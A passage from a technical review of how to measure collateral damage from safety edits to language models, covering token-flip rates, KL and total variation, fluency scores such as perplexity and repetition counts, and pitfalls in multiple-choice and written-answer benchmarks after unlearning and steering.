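Felicio also registered predictions before generating two new sets of data. One test used Python code and eight of the models already in the study. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. The registered range was 0.76 to 1.29, so the prediction would have been hard to fail, but the ratios varied much less than that range allowed. The square-root pattern for KL also held. Three more detailed predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. One was that every kind of alteration would stay within 5.5% of a single curve relating KL to flips. It failed for all eight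 models, whose largest deviations ranged from 7% to 43%.

The other test used three new models and included compressed versions running on real low-precision software, whereas the main study only simulated compression. Of the 38 versions run on that software, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. But on code, the median ratio over all versions fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used total variation to estimate Mistral-Nemo's flip rate on one text from its rate on another, the typical error was 15.6%, above the registered limit of 10%, compared with 51.8% for KL. Total variation gives clearly better estimates than KL, but they are still approximate. When both models are available, Felicio recommends counting the flips directly, which takes no more computing.

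Very small flip rates need a control run. Models usually compute in a 16-bit format that rounds the token scores, which can leave tokens tied for first place. Felicio found exact ties at 1.16% of positions in the typical case. Even a tiny edit can change which tied token comes first, so ties account for most of the flips when the edit is tiny. Computing the final scores at higher precision removes most of these ties. Even without an edit, two programs running the same model disagreed about the top token at roughly 0.2% of positions, so an edit with a flip rate of 0.2% may have changed nothing.

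### Why the ratio may not hold for safety edits

The share of tokens that flip need not match the total variation. Felicio proves that a top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. That minimum is 0.05 when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.45 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. If every position in a text had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, an edit that always moved 0.1 from the top token to the runner-up would flip every token, making the flip rate ten times the total variation, while an edit that always moved 0.1 the other way would flip none.

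In practice the ratio is near one because compression disturbs the token scores in all directions, much as random noise does. When Felicio simulated pure noise, the predicted ratios were within about 4% of the measured ones on average. There is less reason to expect this of safety edits. Steering, for example, adds the same vector at every token, which may repeatedly favour the same few words. The nine kinds of alteration Felicio tested did not include steering or targeted model editing. They included pruning, but only versions that remove a large share of the weights to save memory. Felicio also lists fine-tuning as untested, and this applies to unlearning too because it is a form of further training. After a safety edit, a developer should therefore count flips directly rather than infer them from total variation.

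Token flips and answer flips also need separate counts. Qamar and colleagues compressed several models and tested them on PIQA, the test of physical common sense. A 4-bit Teuken-7B had a total variation of 0.560 and flipped 4.8% of its answers, while its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. A 4-bit Mistral-7B had a total variation of only 0.009 but flipped 3.3%. The researchers computed total variation from the single token that would follow the prompt, but chose each answer by comparing the average log-probability of all the tokens in each option. A model's probabilities for the first token can therefore change while the same option still scores highest, and the highest-scoring option can change because of later tokens.

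A flip rate of zero doesn't always mean that a model has kept its abilities. In the same study, two small models answered "True" to every question in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both before compression and at every compression level. They had no flips, and their accuracy was 62.2%, the share of questions for which "True" was right. The original models showed no reading ability on this test, so it couldn't detect a loss. An evaluator should check that the original model does better than a constant answer before interpreting its flip rate.

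### Equal distances can have opposite results

The main limit of every distance score is that it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Felicio gives an example with Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, where two pruning methods each moved the model by 0.10 nats and produced nearly the same flip rate. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8.

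Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relationship as

edited score = original score + V · (2f − 1) / N

where N is the number of questions, V is the number of right-or-wrong flips, and f is the share of those flips that are improvements. In the exam at the start of this section, V is 120 and f is 0.5, so the score doesn't change. If f were 0.4, the same 120 flips would lower it by 24 questions, or 2.4 points. A distance score may give a fair idea of V, but f decides whether the edit did harm.

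The test used 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, with benchmarks for code, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. Across all the copies, those with a higher KL tended to have a lower average score, with a correlation of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among copies close to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Devstral. Fourteen variants of the measurement, including perplexity, longer texts and KL computed only on answers, gave the same pattern. Even among the close copies, though, KL correlated with the number of flips, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral.

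The correlation's drop to zero is somewhat less striking than it looks. Nikolić and colleagues defined "close" by choosing a KL cutoff below which the correlation was not significant, which makes part of the result circular. They repeated the analysis on copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23, but limiting the range of scores weakens any correlation. With only 16 to 22 copies in each close group, the analysis could also miss a moderate relationship. Their finding that KL distinguishes the badly damaged copies from the rest is secure, but they haven't shown that it carries no information about the good ones.

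A test on individual problems supports their reading. It used programming problems that exactly one of two quantized copies had solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42–49% of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a copy can depart from the original model's wording without breaking the code.

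The sensible way to use distance after a safety edit is to find the answers that changed and read them. Suppose 120 answers flip but accuracy stays the same, because 60 went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. A developer can read the 60 lost answers and look for what they have in common. If 40 of them are about medicine, the edit has a problem that the accuracy score didn't show.

### Which prompts to measure

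A safety edit has to change the model's behaviour on the prompts it targets, so only distance from the original on other prompts is evidence of collateral damage. With compression, any distance is unwelcome because the aim is to preserve the model's behaviour.

Factual edits show how much the choice of prompts matters. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, made 3,000 of them to Llama3-8B-Instruct with several methods, including one of their own called KLOD. They then measured KL from the original, in nats, at the positions where the answer goes:

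| Method | Edited prompts | Edited prompts, ignoring the new answer | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 15.9 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| UltraEdit | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| KLOD | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

UltraEdit and KLOD look equally disruptive on the edited prompts, but on unrelated prompts UltraEdit moved the model four times as far from the original as KLOD did. Even KLOD's shift of 1.1 nats is a lot of damage, since the edited model kept its original predictions in only about 45% of the locality test.

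The measure in the middle column separates the intended change from any others, even on an edited prompt. Suppose the original model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the edit is meant to promote the last. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. The full KL is 1.4 nats. If the evaluator drops the promoted answer and rescales the other two to sum to one, their probabilities are two-thirds and one-third both before and after the edit, so the KL is zero.

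After unlearning, the original model is the wrong standard on the forget set, because it still contains the information the edit should remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forget set, using a symmetric version of KL on both the forget and retain sets. Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large language model, so most have to use the original model's behaviour on other data as the reference. The retain set is a poor choice for this comparison if the edit was trained on it. Some unlearning methods, including those in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), directly minimise KL on the retain set, which a later section discusses.

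The most informative prompts are close to the target without being part of it. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering towards refusal, pairs each of 900 harmful requests with a safe one on the same subject. One harmful prompt asks how to launder money through a film's crowdfunding campaign, and its safe partner asks how independent film-makers legitimately build support for such a campaign. Low distance on the safe prompts would be much stronger evidence that a refusal edit is precise than low distance on Wikipedia articles.

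Even on the right prompts, averaging over tokens can hide a serious change. In the earlier example, an edit cuts the probability of a helpful answer's first token from 0.9 to 0.05, so the model now usually opens with an apology. Total variation at that position is at least 0.85. Averaged over the 300 tokens of the answer, it is only about 0.003, and the flip rate is one in 300, yet the user gets a refusal. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) avoids this by measuring KL only at the last token of the question, where the model is about to start its reply. It also adds a more readable figure based on how many of the model's most likely tokens stay the same.

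The same thing can happen across prompts. If 99 prompts have a KL of 0.001 and one has a KL of 0.9, the average is 0.01, which would meet a limit of 0.02. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* distinguishes a limit on the average from a stricter rule that every prompt must meet the limit. The stricter rule would catch the one bad prompt, but it gets harder to pass as the test set grows, and a single noisy prompt can make a good edit fail. Reporting the average along with the worst few prompts shows a developer how much the model changed overall and which cases to read.

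All of these scores compare the models on fixed text, so both models have the same preceding words at each position. In real use, each generated token becomes part of the model's input for the next ones, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. If 1% of top tokens flip and the flips are independent, only about 5% of 300-token answers would be identical under greedy decoding. Flips tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher. The answers that differ may be as good as the originals or may become repetitive, and telling which requires generating text with the edited model.

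## Fluency of the text the model writes

A model can predict human-written text well and still write badly, so some damage appears only in text that the edited model generates. Evaluators mainly score this text by measuring its perplexity under a second model, counting its repetitions, or having a language model grade it. Researchers call all three "fluency", although the scores often disagree.

### Perplexity under a second model

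Generated-text perplexity uses the same formula as fixed-text perplexity, but the edited model writes the text and an unedited model supplies the token probabilities. The edited model can't reliably score its own text, because an edit that makes it repeat itself also raises the probability it gives to the repetition. A very high score often means the text is unlike ordinary writing, such as a string of unrelated words.

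Text can get a low perplexity because it is clear or because it repeats itself. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered a small open model towards the concept "carrot", and it repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Suppose the sentence has ten tokens and the second model's average loss on the first copy is 3 nats per token, a perplexity of about 20. On later copies, it can predict each token from the previous copy, so the loss might drop to 0.05 nats per token. Over ten copies, the average is (3 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.345 nats, a perplexity of about 1.4, which hardly any useful text would match.

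Macocco and colleagues give real examples, scored with an unedited 13-billion-parameter model:

| Generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.3 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 |
| A sentence about London's finance industry and population | 14.4 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.5 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 |

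The only useless text has the best score. The question at the bottom is grammatical, but the unexpected word "carrot" raises its perplexity a lot because the text is so short. A single token with a probability of 0.0001 roughly triples the perplexity of an eight-token text, but adds only about 10% in a text of 100 tokens.

Good writing with unusual word choices also tends to have a higher perplexity than dull prose. For example, when asked to describe a sound, a model fine-tuned on sentences about socks wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". An edit that reduced a model's writing to short, predictable sentences could therefore improve its perplexity score while making the model less useful to a novelist.

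### Counting repetition

The simplest count is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Ten copies of the sentence still have six different words, but out of 100, so the ratio drops to 0.06.

Papers on unlearning and model editing often report n-gram entropy instead. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the entropy is

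H = −Σ f(k) · log₂ f(k)

where f(k) is the share of the text's n-grams that are n-gram k. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) uses a weighted average of the entropies for pairs and triples, and *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives triples twice the weight of pairs. For pairs alone, the carrot loop has an entropy of about 2.7 bits. A text with 100 pairs, all different, has 6.6 bits.

Length affects both measures. As a text gets longer, its type-token ratio falls, because words like "the" repeat, and its highest possible entropy rises. Safety edits often shorten answers, which complicates comparisons with the original model. A twelve-word refusal has eleven pairs of adjacent words, so its entropy can't exceed 3.5 bits, which is not far above that of the carrot loop. If average entropy drops after an edit, the model may be looping or just refusing more.

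Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, a study of repetition in pruned models, use a measure that corrects for length:

EAD = N / (V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C))

N is the number of different tokens, C the total number of tokens and V the effective vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in C random draws. With V at 1,000, the denominator is 95 for a text of 100 tokens and 632 for a text of 1,000, so the longer text doesn't score lower for repeating common words at the expected rate.

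A score's meaning for users is clearer if it gives the share of answers that loop. Lee and colleagues flag a text when one repeated sequence of 4 to 16 tokens covers more than 30% of it. Dong and colleagues' detector for their detoxified models also flags texts dominated by one token and texts that end in a loop. They set it to flag only extreme cases, so it will miss milder repetition.

Ordinary text contains some repetition, so the target for a model's output should be above zero. In the Wikipedia text that Lee and colleagues used as a reference, 2.6% of three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 13.3% in text from a pruned and retrained Llama-3.1-8B.

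Counts of repetition can't detect nonsense, since words picked at random from a dictionary would score almost perfectly. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, steered two Llama models towards values such as fairness and tradition, and measured repetition and gibberish separately:

| How they set the steering | Repetition rate | Gibberish rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strength calibrated for each prompt | 17.3% | 0.7% |
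| Direction from principal components | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Direction from a difference of averages | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The calibrated method, their default, produces the least gibberish and the most repetition. They report a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and conclude that degradation is minimal. That conclusion is hard to accept given the repetition rate of 17.3%, because loops lower perplexity and can offset increases caused by other damage. But their comparison doesn't include a repetition rate for the unsteered models, so it doesn't show how much of the looping came from the edit.

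*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two kinds of measure by dividing the squared share of distinct word pairs by the logarithm of perplexity, so repetitive text and incoherent text both score low.

### A language model as the judge

A judge model can detect awkward phrasing and bad grammar as well as loops. Macocco and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model grade each text from 0 to 2. A 0 meant very unnatural text, such as incomprehensible or repetitive text, a 1 meant noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and a 2 meant almost perfect fluency. They asked for the grade before the explanation, which improved agreement with human grades and cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10.

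To check the judge, the researchers graded 1,200 texts themselves using the same instructions, without knowing which model or method had produced each one. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The weighting penalizes a gap of two grades more than a gap of one. For fluency, kappa was 0.62. The judge and the human gave the same grade to 1,004 of the 1,188 texts in the final comparison and were two grades apart on 15.

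The judge and the human agreed less on whether a text followed its instruction, with a kappa of 0.46. In 176 cases the judge gave a 2 where the human gave a 1. Many of these texts only expanded on the prompt. For example, an answer to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief".

On 30 texts that all the researchers graded, their agreement with one another averaged 0.82 across the measures. The judge is therefore probably a noisier grader than a second person. The human graders also ran the study, and ordinary users might have different standards.

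A three-point scale also saturates, because a text that already earns a 2 can't score higher and may still earn a 2 if it gets slightly worse. A careful editor might give the original model's answers 9 out of 10 and the edited model's 7, but if the judge gives both a 2, the measured loss is zero. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) instead uses a scale from 0 to 4, which separates flawless text from fluent text with minor stylistic problems.

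*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) scores text with a much smaller model trained to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones, and usually counts a text as fluent if it scores at least 0.95 out of 1. This takes little compute, but a pass mark ignores differences among the texts that pass. A classifier trained on single sentences might also pass the loop, because every copy of the carrot sentence is grammatical.

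### How well the cheap scores match the judge

Macocco and colleagues then compared the cheap scores with the judge's grades. They tested five ways of making a model write about a chosen concept:

- prompting, which adds an instruction such as "You are an expert of carrots"
- supervised fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept
- ITI, which steers along a direction that a classifier uses to separate texts with and without the concept
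- CAA, which steers along the average difference between the two sets of activations
- Linear AcT, which learns a linear map from one set of activations to the other

The first experiment used three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. For each of 60 concepts, every combination of model and method produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens from generic prompts such as "Tell a story". A second experiment used the same five methods to reduce toxic language.

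In the base models, steering strong enough to bring in the concept made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Prompting and fine-tuning brought in the concept with less damage, but they were worse than steering at removing toxicity.

The instruction-tuned models barely responded when the researchers steered them towards a concept. Their text was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text, and their fluency grades stayed close to 2. Those high grades are weak evidence about whether steering is safe, because it had hardly any of its intended effect. This lack of evidence matters because most safety edits are meant for instruction-tuned models. To measure how much an edit harms fluency, researchers have to test it at a strength at which it works.

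To compare the scores, the researchers averaged each one within every combination of model and method, including the unedited models, which gave 48 averages. The rank correlation with the judge's fluency grade was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio.

Perplexity can still be useful despite the zero correlation. If it jumps far above the original model's, an evaluator should read some of the output. There was no steady trend because low perplexity came from both loops and plain, fluent text, while high perplexity came from both odd and ornate text. Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models but not for judging single texts. Their result gives little support for using it to compare models, since the zero correlation comes from averages over whole models and methods.

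There are also reasons to be cautious about the 0.81 correlation. The judge's instructions list repetition as a reason to give a 0, so some of the agreement is built in. The failures were mostly loops, which are what the ratio measures. An edit that caused grammatical errors or poor word choices could leave the ratio unchanged, and the researchers doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for subtler methods. A correlation between averages also doesn't show that the ratio can grade an individual answer.

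### How decoding settings hide loops

Loops can become much more common without much change in fixed-text perplexity. Lee and colleagues explain this by separating the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If R is the probability that a text enters a loop and ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more token, then

P(long loop) ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of consecutive steps that make the loop long enough to count. With ℓ at 50, ρ^ℓ is 0.61 when ρ is 0.99, but only 0.08 when ρ is 0.95. A small change in the probability of each token thus makes a large difference to the number of loops. Human text contains few loops, so perplexity on it barely registers the change.

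Loops are also easy to disrupt at the start. Under sampling, 5.9% of the unpruned model's texts looped. When the researchers changed only the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's two most probable options, the share fell to 0.7%.

They measured how often a Llama model looped before and after pruning, with some retraining after the pruning:

| Model | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
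|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned by narrowing layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Pruned by removing layers | 15.4% | 63.7% |

Pruning more than doubled the rate of looping under both greedy decoding and sampling. But a developer who compared the original model under greedy decoding with a pruned model under sampling would wrongly conclude that pruning had stopped the looping.

Of two retrained versions of a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, the one with slightly better fixed-text perplexity looped more often. It had a perplexity of 21.7 and looped in 7.3% of texts. The other, trained with both of the researchers' methods against repetition, had a perplexity of 23.1 and looped in only 0.6%.

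Reducing looping doesn't always improve the typical answer. One of the two methods, used alone, cut looping from 7.3% to 1.7%, yet a judge comparing texts from before and after preferred each version equally often. Loops had affected only a small share of the texts, so removing them could not change the overall preference much, though a looping answer is worthless to the user who gets it.

Developers can also suppress loops while the model runs. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and a stricter rule forbids any n-gram from appearing twice. With a ban on repeated triples, the carrot model could write "If you are a carrot, then you are", but the next word could not be "a", because "you are a" has already appeared. The ban would stop the loop and raise the text's type-token ratio, but it would not repair the damage the edit did to the model's probabilities.

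*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that these penalties also suppress useful repetition, such as the line breaks in a chat template, because they don't distinguish it from the start of a loop. It proposes a penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage and ignores matches across line breaks. This should preserve more of the formatting, but it would hide a damaged model's loops as effectively as the other penalties.

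An evaluator looking for damage should first run both models with all repetition penalties turned off, as Macocco and colleagues did. A second run with the settings users will get shows how much of the damage they will see.

### Fluent text can still be useless

Text can be fluent without answering the request. Macocco and colleagues steered a model towards skating and asked it to narrate a conflict, and it gave a readable reply saying that the sport is often played in pairs. They had told their fluency judge to ignore relevance, so going off topic shouldn't have lowered the grade. Evasive answers can be fluent too. An unedited Qwen3-8B answered "Tell a secret" with "I don't have secrets to share." If an edit made a model politely refuse every question, its fluency grade could still be perfect.

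A direct comparison of answers catches some of this. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, gave a judge general instructions along with the answers of the original and the unlearned model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the unlearned model won, with ties counting as half, so 50% means no overall change. They also measured MMLU accuracy and an n-gram entropy score, on which lower means more repetitive:

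| Model | MMLU | Entropy score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 66.6% | 546 | 50.0% |
| After unlearning with JensUn | 65.3% | 236 | 11.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 70.1% | 529 | 50.0% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 68.1% | 543 | 33.5% |

With JensUn, the MMLU score shows little sign of a problem, but the entropy score shows that the model's writing has collapsed. With NPO, the entropy score is slightly better than the original model's, yet the judge clearly preferred the original's answers. These are single runs, but the 16-point drop in win rate is large enough to investigate, and a check for repetition alone would have missed it.

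Fluent text can also be false, and the error may barely affect perplexity. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. If the model copies some very long string correctly and with near certainty, it will write the same string after one bit of the input is flipped, and so get that bit wrong. This happens because, in the common kinds of transformer that the proof covers, changing one token in a long enough input barely changes the output probabilities. The loss on the flipped bit has an upper limit, so it adds less to the average loss as the string grows. If the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the correct value of the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, perplexity is still only about 1.007.

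The proof concerns perplexity on the correct answer, but averaging hides a wrong digit in a long generated answer in the same way.

Veličković and colleagues show that overconfidence can also give the more accurate of two models a worse perplexity. Suppose two models do a yes-or-no task, and each has the same confidence in every answer it gives. A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.70 nats, because each confident mistake adds a large loss.

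Researchers trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. On strings as short as those in training, saved versions of the model with lower perplexity were usually more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and the accuracy score. On much longer strings, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. An edit that changes only a model's confidence can also raise or lower its perplexity without changing any of its answers under greedy decoding.

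## Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

Evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, to check whether an edited model's answers are right. Measures of fluency or of distance from the original model don't show this. A common choice in work on safety edits is MMLU, whose test set has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects.

### Scoring by letter

In the usual set-up, the prompt gives the question and four options labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator runs the model once, reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable of the four as the model's answer. This is fast and needs no grader, but it ignores every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose B is right:

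| Model | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Edited | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.993 |

Both models get credit. But if the edited model had to write its answer, it would almost certainly not start with an answer letter, and the rest could be nonsense.

Fan and colleagues used NPO, an unlearning method that treats forget-set text as answers to avoid, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3 8B. On WMDP questions, the unlearned model gave low and nearly identical scores to the four answer letters, while its top-scoring tokens were meaningless. On one question, it scored D highest of the four letters instead of the correct B, and when it had to write an answer, it repeated "@nate". Letter scoring treats this as an ordinary wrong answer, and wrong answers on forget-set topics count as success. If the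 model collapsed in the same way on a question about contract law, it would still be marked correct as long as the right letter scored slightly higher than the others.

When a model can fail to answer, its score depends heavily on whether unanswered questions count. Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) reported accuracy both over all questions and over only those the model answered. After they applied LLMU, a form of gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B got 3.0% of WMDP's biology questions right overall but 59.4% of those it answered, so it answered only about one in twenty. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score far below that suggests that the model isn't choosing among the options.

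Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that perplexity reveals. When Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to remove biology in general, Llama's perplexity on web text rose from 13.6 to 2,870, but its accuracy on MMLU's other subjects fell only from 64.1% to 60.7%. They accepted only models that scored above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so this one could presumably still hold some sort of conversation.

Guessing also makes losses of knowledge look smaller. If a model knows a share k of the answers on four-choice questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A model expected to score 65% therefore knows about 53% of the answers, and if k falls by 20 percentage points, the expected score falls by only 15.

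### Scoring a written solution

Other benchmarks require the model to write its own answer. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. In both, the model writes out its working and the evaluator compares the final answer with an answer key. For coding tasks, the evaluator runs the model's program against a set of tests. In open question answering, a judge or a text-matching rule compares the model's answer with a reference.

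A written solution is more fragile than a multiple-choice letter because an error in any of its tokens can make the final answer wrong. If a solution takes 150 tokens and each has a 0.1% chance of such an error, about 86% of solutions avoid one. If an edit raises that chance to 0.3%, only about 64% do, while accuracy on a single-token answer falls by just 0.2 percentage points. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself, so it overstates the effect for models that check their work.

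These tests also have weaknesses. A model gets credit for a correct final number even if its working is garbled, and it can lose credit for a correct solution if the grading program can't find the answer (see the next section). Longer answers also vary more between runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the accuracy of reasoning models shifted by up to 9% after changes that should have made no difference, such as running them on other hardware.

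### Twelve unlearning methods

Fan and colleagues used both kinds of test to compare twelve unlearning methods in three families:

- Five methods, including NPO, push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original's.
- Four, including RMU, disrupt its activations on forget-set text.
- Three, including DPO, train it to decline questions about the forget set.

One study compared unlearning methods by applying each to Llama-3 8B with the same biology forget set and a retain set of Wikipedia text. To measure which abilities the model kept, the study averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and separately averaged scores on two tests with written answers (GSM8K and IFEval).

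NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice averages, but NPO's average on the written tests was much lower. TAR, which builds on RMU to make unlearning harder to reverse, also did much worse than RMU on the written tests. DPO's MMLU score was not clearly better than those of the NPO family, and earlier researchers had concluded that DPO had no advantage in preserving abilities. But its scores on the written tests GSM8K and IFEval stayed close to the original model's.

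The comparison of NPO with RMU is weaker evidence against MMLU than it first appears. An appendix gives their accuracy on three versions of each unlearned model:

| Method and test | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, WMDP (lower is better) | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| RMU, WMDP (lower is better) | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| NPO, MMLU | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| RMU, MMLU | 60% | 59% | 56% |

The two methods removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge, but the model edited with NPO scored 14 points lower on MMLU. If these are the same models, MMLU alone showed that NPO did more damage, and averaging its score with those from the other two multiple-choice tests hid the gap. DPO is a better example of a method for which MMLU gave misleading results.

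The retain set may explain part of the pattern. Encyclopedia text contains few worked solutions or instructions, so training on it did little to protect problem solving and instruction following. One variant, NPO+IRM, used GSM8K problems during unlearning, so its GSM8K score is poor evidence about reasoning in general.

Severe damage shows up in both formats. After Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to remove the WMDP material from Llama-3-8B, the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 to 5.17. These figures don't show how much damage LLMU typically does, because the researchers searched for settings until they found a model that scored below 20% on the unlearning test, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. The MMLU and MT-Bench results are both just above those minimums.

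The 4-bit column shows why it matters to test the version that users will get. On a separate benchmark built from books, Fan and colleagues' RMU model scored 59.6 on questions about material it was meant to keep, but 25.8 after 4-bit compression.

### Why steering studies disagree

Two studies reported different effects of steering on MMLU scores. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reported that accuracy was "virtually unchanged", with maximum changes typically below 5 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reported a 16-point loss with one of its methods.

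Li and colleagues steered six models towards and away from three traits and tested them on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The table gives the largest change in either direction for each model, in percentage points:

| Model | Unsteered MMLU | Largest MMLU change | Largest TriviaQA change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6% | 8.5 | 3.7 |
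| Qwen 7B | 46.1% | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2% | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Ten of the twelve changes are below 5 points, but some of them are weak evidence about the effect of steering. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Qwen 7B started 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B, which suggests a problem with the test set-up, and its 12.3-point change was a gain. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, in every condition. That is hard to believe when the same edit changed one model's MMLU score by 12 points, and the steering may not have affected the TriviaQA answers at all. The most useful results are the MMLU scores of the other three Qwen models, which changed little, and of Llama 7B, which fell by up to 8.5 points.

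Herbster and colleagues had a harder job for steering. A malicious system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to lie or to be cold towards users, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. They compared three methods:

- SwFC adds the same vector to every token.
- StTP acts only on tokens whose position along the honesty or compassion direction is below a threshold, and moves them all to one target position.
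- StMP acts on the same tokens but moves each in proportion to how far below the threshold it is.

They then measured MMLU at the strengths they had chosen for each method. Honesty here is a judge's score out of 100 under the malicious prompt:

| Method | MMLU, steering for honesty | MMLU, steering for compassion | Honesty restored to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% | 24 |
| SwFC | about 69% | about 75% | 75 |
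| StTP | 65.8% | 78.3% | 77 |
| StMP | 78.9% | 82.1% | 62 |

If the model guesses when it doesn't know, StTP's 65.8% means that the share of answers it knew fell from about 76% to 54%.

The researchers traced that loss to harmless prompts. On this model, tokens in those prompts often fell below the honesty threshold, so StTP steered them as if they were dishonest. If the threshold is 5 and the target is 28, StTP moves a harmless token at 4.9 by 23.1. StMP multiplies the distance below the threshold by eight at the strength they used, so it moves the same token by only 0.8. The damage also depended on the model. On Qwen3.6-27B, steering for honesty with StTP changed MMLU by no more than about 0.6 points.

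Steering strength probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Li and colleagues added up to 1.5 times the average difference between examples with and without a trait. Herbster and colleagues used SwFC, which works in similar units, at strengths of 2 for compassion and 4 for honesty, and MMLU scores fell by about 7 and 13 points respectively. The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of measuring the difference weren't the same, but it fits a pattern in which stronger steering lowers benchmark scores more. StMP had a good MMLU score but also the weakest effect on honesty, so a fair ranking would compare the methods at equal honesty.

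In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that how much capability a model loses depends on the steering method. They tuned each of four methods for the strongest control and averaged the scores from four capability tests. CAA, the method Li and colleagues used, was often close to harmless on Llama models, while two methods based on principal components caused larger and more consistent losses. All four tests were multiple choice, so the study can't show whether the steered models could still write out a solution.

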